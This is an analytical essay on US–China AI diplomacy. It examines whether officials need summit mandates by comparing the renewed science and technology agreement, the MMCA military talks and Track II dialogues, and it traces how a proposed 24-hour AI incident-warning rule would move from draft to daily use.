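Chinese ministries draft treaties whether or not a summit has called for them. But a ministry that started a new AI text with the Americans on its own initiative would intrude on diplomacy and national security, which the Party reserves for its central leadership. A summit mandate protects the drafters from the accusation of overstepping, though someone above them still has to approve the result.

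Incident thresholds are harder to settle because they would hurt some agencies' interests. If China had to report every AI system that broke into a foreign network, its security ministry would worry about exposing its own operations. Officials with a mandate could probably agree on a threshold for accidents at civilian companies. But only Xi could make the security services or the military accept one that applied to them, and American officials would need their president's backing for the same reason.

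Much of the material on testing is already public. Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposed starting the talks with how to test models for extreme risks. It reports that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests, and that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark found the results similar to his company's. Researchers can compare published methods without high-level approval. Results on an unreleased model are more sensitive because they may show an attacker what the model can do, and the companies would have to agree to share them.

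### A binding agreement that officials renewed

The US–China science and technology agreement is the best example of what officials can do without a summit. Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the original in January 1979. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024) describes it as an umbrella for about 30 protocols between agencies and 40 sub-agreements, in fields from farming to nuclear fusion. The agreement is legally binding, but American law does not require the Senate to ratify it.

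The science and technology agreement can be extended with a very short document. The U.S. Department of State's *Scientific and Technological Cooperation* (2018) reproduces an extension from January 2018 that has only two articles, in equally authentic English and Chinese texts. The extension entered into force on signature and applied retroactively from October 2017, when the agreement had expired.

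The two governments extended the agreement again in June 2018, with amendments, but the renewal due in 2023 was much harder. Officials gave the agreement two six-month extensions while they negotiated, then let it lapse on August 27, 2024. On December 13 they signed a protocol in Beijing that extended it for five years from the date it lapsed. VOA's *US, China sign 5-year amended agreement on science and technology cooperation* does not attribute the protocol to an instruction from Biden or Xi, although the Lima summit four weeks earlier may have improved the mood. The science ministry probably did not act entirely alone, because Chinese law requires agreements made in the government's name to go to the State Council.

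Chinese officials accepted three main amendments, all of which the United States had sought, according to CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*. The amendments limit the agreement to government work in the hard sciences, add an annex on sharing data, and add protection for researchers. Under the new text, neither government "should arbitrarily detain" people or stop them from leaving the country because of joint projects. Chinese officials agreed to this clause without a president present, even though it concerns the powers of China's security services. However, "should" is weaker than "shall", and the clause protects only people who cooperate under the agreement. VOA also reports that the agreement includes a procedure for disputes and a right to cancel projects over "bad faith action".

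ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China*, an Associated Press report, reports that the agreement covers only basic research and does not support the development of critical and emerging technologies, including AI and quantum computing. Washington wanted a narrower agreement, and several members of Congress had argued that the old one helped the Chinese military. So AI's exclusion does not show that Chinese officials would have needed Xi's permission to include it.

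The agreement's legal force did not guarantee cooperation either. The Congressional Research Service notes that in 2019, while it was in effect, China cut off access to US-funded coronavirus research in Wuhan.

### What military officers can do, and how easily it stops

The Chinese and US defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) in January 1998, less than three months after Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced it at a summit. Under the agreement, naval and air officers meet to discuss dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. At a meeting in Hawaii in May 2026, they assessed how both sides had carried out safety rules that the ministries adopted in 2014, according to *China, US militaries highlight value of good communication* (Jiang, 2026). Officers conduct this regular compliance review without their leaders.

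The MMCA talks have continued through some bad periods in US-China relations. KOB's *US and Chinese military officials hold talks on maritime security* reports that officers met in Shanghai on April 2 and 3, 2025, while the tariff war was getting worse. Baird Maritime's *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese Navy says* identifies this as the first working-level military meeting of Trump's second term. Trump and Xi did not meet until that October, so the established talks had continued without a new summit.

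China cancelled three sets of military talks with the United States over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, including the MMCA meetings and talks between theatre commanders, who run operations in a whole region (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, 2022). Observers quoted by China Daily (2022) said the cancellations raised the risk of conflict between the two militaries. China evidently accepted that risk to show its anger.

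Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to restore these contacts, but the theatre commanders, Admiral Samuel Paparo and General Wu Yanan, did not speak until September 2024, when they held a video call about the region that includes the South China Sea. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. and Chinese Military Leaders Meet to Defuse S. China Sea Tensions* notes that the call took ten months to arrange. The American account, *Readout of Commander U.S. Indo-Pacific Command call with PLA Southern Theater Commander* (Smith, 2024), describes the call as a "deliverable" from the presidents' meeting. China's Defence Ministry also traced it to the leaders' consensus, according to *Chinese, US theater commanders hold video call* (Jiang, 2024).

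The call is good evidence that senior officers needed a summit mandate to resume contact after a political break. The Chinese reference to a consensus is weaker evidence by itself, because China's navy also said that a leaders' consensus had guided the May 2026 MMCA meeting, and those talks take place twice a year anyway.

### What unofficial talks contribute

In Track II talks, scholars and former officials can discuss ideas before their governments have a position. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run such a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. By June 2026 they had held 14 rounds, and each side had published three reports on terminology, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

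The dialogue also produced a shared glossary of AI terms in August 2024. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua participant, told China Daily that the two sides wanted both to agree on definitions and to understand why theirs differed. This helps officials prepare, since they might otherwise have to spend their first meeting finding out what the other side means by terms such as "risk".

Track II participants also draft proposals, and in September 2026 two of them published ideas for reducing military risks. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a military hotline for AI incidents and a common definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments could not use the same words to justify different levels of machine autonomy. AsiaOne's *US,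 China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that neither government publicly endorsed the proposals.

David Edelman, a former American official in the dialogue, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability" about the results. A government can float an idea through scholars and disown it if the other side reacts badly. For the same reason, the results commit nobody, and the scholars have no authority to sign for a state, give orders to a ministry or open a channel. Sullivan values their work but thinks there is "no substitute" for talks between governments.

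Their influence on officials is hard to measure. Experts were discussing an AI incident line well before Bessent proposed one, but this does not show that he got the idea from them. Other Track II groups also send recommendations to both governments. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) came from a Beijing dialogue on the digital economy that was under way the day Trump and Xi met in Busan.

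### How to run the official talks

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, want a continuing exchange between technical specialists in which each side would explain how it tests models and limits the damage they could do. The talks would start with hacking, weapons of mass destruction, and AI errors that could cripple infrastructure, and would leave out export controls and limits on open-source models.

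Once their leaders had given permission, officials could run such an exchange with few further decisions. But it would not produce a binding commitment, a goal MacCarthy and Schonander openly reject. They want each delegation to include both senior officials and specialists, to avoid another mismatch like the one in Geneva. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* favours talks but is more cautious about where they might lead, and it opposes any enforceable limit on American AI companies.

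Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council, also wants a narrow agenda, but he does not expect talks alone to change China's behaviour. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations before the May 2026 summit, he argues that Beijing cares more about catching up than about shared risks. He would close the gaps in the chip controls and try to widen the American lead in AI from about eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. In his view, China would then fear American AI enough to accept and keep limits on both sides.

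McGuire's argument is strongest about agreements that would slow China's AI development. China has accepted no such limit, and he is right that one would be very hard to verify. His argument is weaker about agreements that don't restrict anyone's models. He cites the American–Soviet hotline of 1963 as an early step in arms control, and in September 2026 China accepted an AI incident channel without the maximum pressure he recommends. The lead he wants to widen may also be shrinking. According to Bloomberg Intelligence figures cited in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), top Chinese models trail American ones by about 3 percent on benchmarks, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. Benchmark scores are an imperfect measure of military or economic advantage, and tighter controls might reverse the trend.

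Chinese experts want less pressure and more detailed arrangements. Xiao asks both governments not to impose new sanctions just before a dialogue. She would start with emergency contact points between agencies and add a joint technical group that meets regularly. She also criticises Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda, which has left the United States to shape most of the proposals. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), her Tsinghua colleague Sun Chenghao suggests naming the responsible departments and deciding which incidents require a warning. Zhou Bo, also at Tsinghua, wants clear conditions for when one side should contact the other.

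These suggestions appeared in September, and Western experts proposed similar first steps at a Brookings event on October 6. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie hoped the November talks would create a regular dialogue and a way to communicate about AI incidents that cross borders. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, preferred standards and guidelines to arms control, which he thought was the wrong model because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data.

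Nearly everyone wants a narrow agenda, so the main dispute is about pressure. The chip rule of November 2026 was a small test of McGuire's approach, and the Shenzhen summit three days later produced no joint wording on AI. The result proves little, because McGuire was recommending a long campaign and the summit was also poorly prepared.

Godek and Elmgren offer the most detailed plan in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They would copy the MMCA's format of regular meetings with a narrow scope, and add separate groups for civilian and military questions. Officials would agree on definitions, share information, set procedures for warning each other and meet after an incident to review it. The plan would give technical officials steady work between summits. It would also have the MMCA's main weakness, which is that China can cancel the meetings over something unrelated.

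### One rule, from draft to daily use

In an afternoon, experts could draft a rule requiring each of the two governments to warn the other within 24 hours if an AI system from its territory escapes control and enters important networks in the other country. Lawfare published a proposal for an AI incident hotline soon after the Geneva talks in 2024, but more than two years passed before the leaders endorsed a channel. A draft can stall immediately because no official wants it or because a new administration has no interest in the subject.

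Next, officials have to agree on who is responsible for the rule. In China, the Foreign Ministry, the Commerce Ministry and several other agencies could claim a part in it. AsiaOne reports that the National Security Council, the State Department and the Pentagon share responsibility in Washington. Any one agency could object that the rule would expose a secret operation. The easiest compromise would be to replace "within 24 hours" with "promptly" and "important networks" with "serious incidents", but that would leave the hard part, the deadline and the rule's scope, undecided.

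The 24-hour rule would then go to the leaders. Their approval was the quick part of the process in September 2026, but they approved only a means of sending a warning, with no public rule on when to send one. This time they would also have to decide whether the 24-hour rule covered military systems.

Even with a clear rule, neither government could report an incident it did not know about. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities have most of the knowledge of advanced AI while governments have the authority to act. If a company waited a week to tell its government, the 24-hour deadline would be useless. Each country would need domestic rules that made companies report quickly, and officials who could understand the reports.

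The rule might well fail when one side calls. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, Chinese officials refused to answer American calls on the existing military crisis line. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University thinks the Chinese system discourages junior officers from talking before the leadership has settled on a response, which she says "may take days if not longer". That would be far too long if an AI system were moving through a power company's network.

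Xi could reduce this problem by approving a short standard reply in advance. Without asking anyone, the duty officer could then confirm the incident, say whether it seemed accidental and promise another call. Party rules already let officials act first in an emergency and report afterwards, but a nervous officer would be much safer with a specific instruction. The American officer would need similar authority. A ministry can provide the staff and telephone itself, but it probably cannot give an officer permission to reply without asking.

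After the first few warnings, officials would have to meet to review whether the rule worked. If China suspended those meetings during a dispute over Taiwan, communication through the channel might stop just as a misunderstanding became more likely. The leaders could try to prevent this by agreeing in advance to keep the channel open in a crisis, though China might still not answer.

### The case against relying on summits

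Summits often leave too little time for preparation. Ryan Hass of Brookings, who worked on Xi's 2015 state visit as an American official, calls the Geneva talks "shambolic" on Brookings' podcast, complaining that the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what they could achieve. The leaders had ordered those talks at a summit in one vague sentence. In September 2026, the envoys had only a few days to prepare the AI results. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the Washington summit as ending without a formal AI agreement.

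Leaders also have reasons to prefer vague words. They can jointly announce "risks and benefits" after an hour of talks, while defining "incident" might start a quarrel with their own security services. The whole process also depends on the two leaders. Trump did not inherit Biden's interest in AI talks, and a quarrel between Trump and Xi could stop the current talks.

The argument for seeking leaders' backing is that officials without it have produced even less on AI. No official round of AI talks is known to have taken place between Geneva and the Beijing summit two years later. The US and Chinese theatre commanders could have telephoned each other in August 2022, but they did not speak until the two presidents had told them to. Kyle Chan of Brookings said at the October event that a "green light from the top" matters even if the first talks achieve little.

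This comparison is somewhat unfair to the officials, since Washington did not want AI talks for much of that time. When both governments wanted to keep the science agreement, officials wrote a legally binding text with a procedure for disputes, more detailed than any a summit has produced on AI. But they were amending an agreement that Carter and Deng had signed in 1979, so nobody had to persuade either leadership to start cooperating.

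Officials working on AI have no such foundation yet. A summit could provide one by naming the departments responsible, setting a meeting schedule and saying what the officials may decide. The MMCA began with a similar decision by two presidents in 1997, and officers were still meeting under it in 2026, even though China cancelled the talks in 2022.
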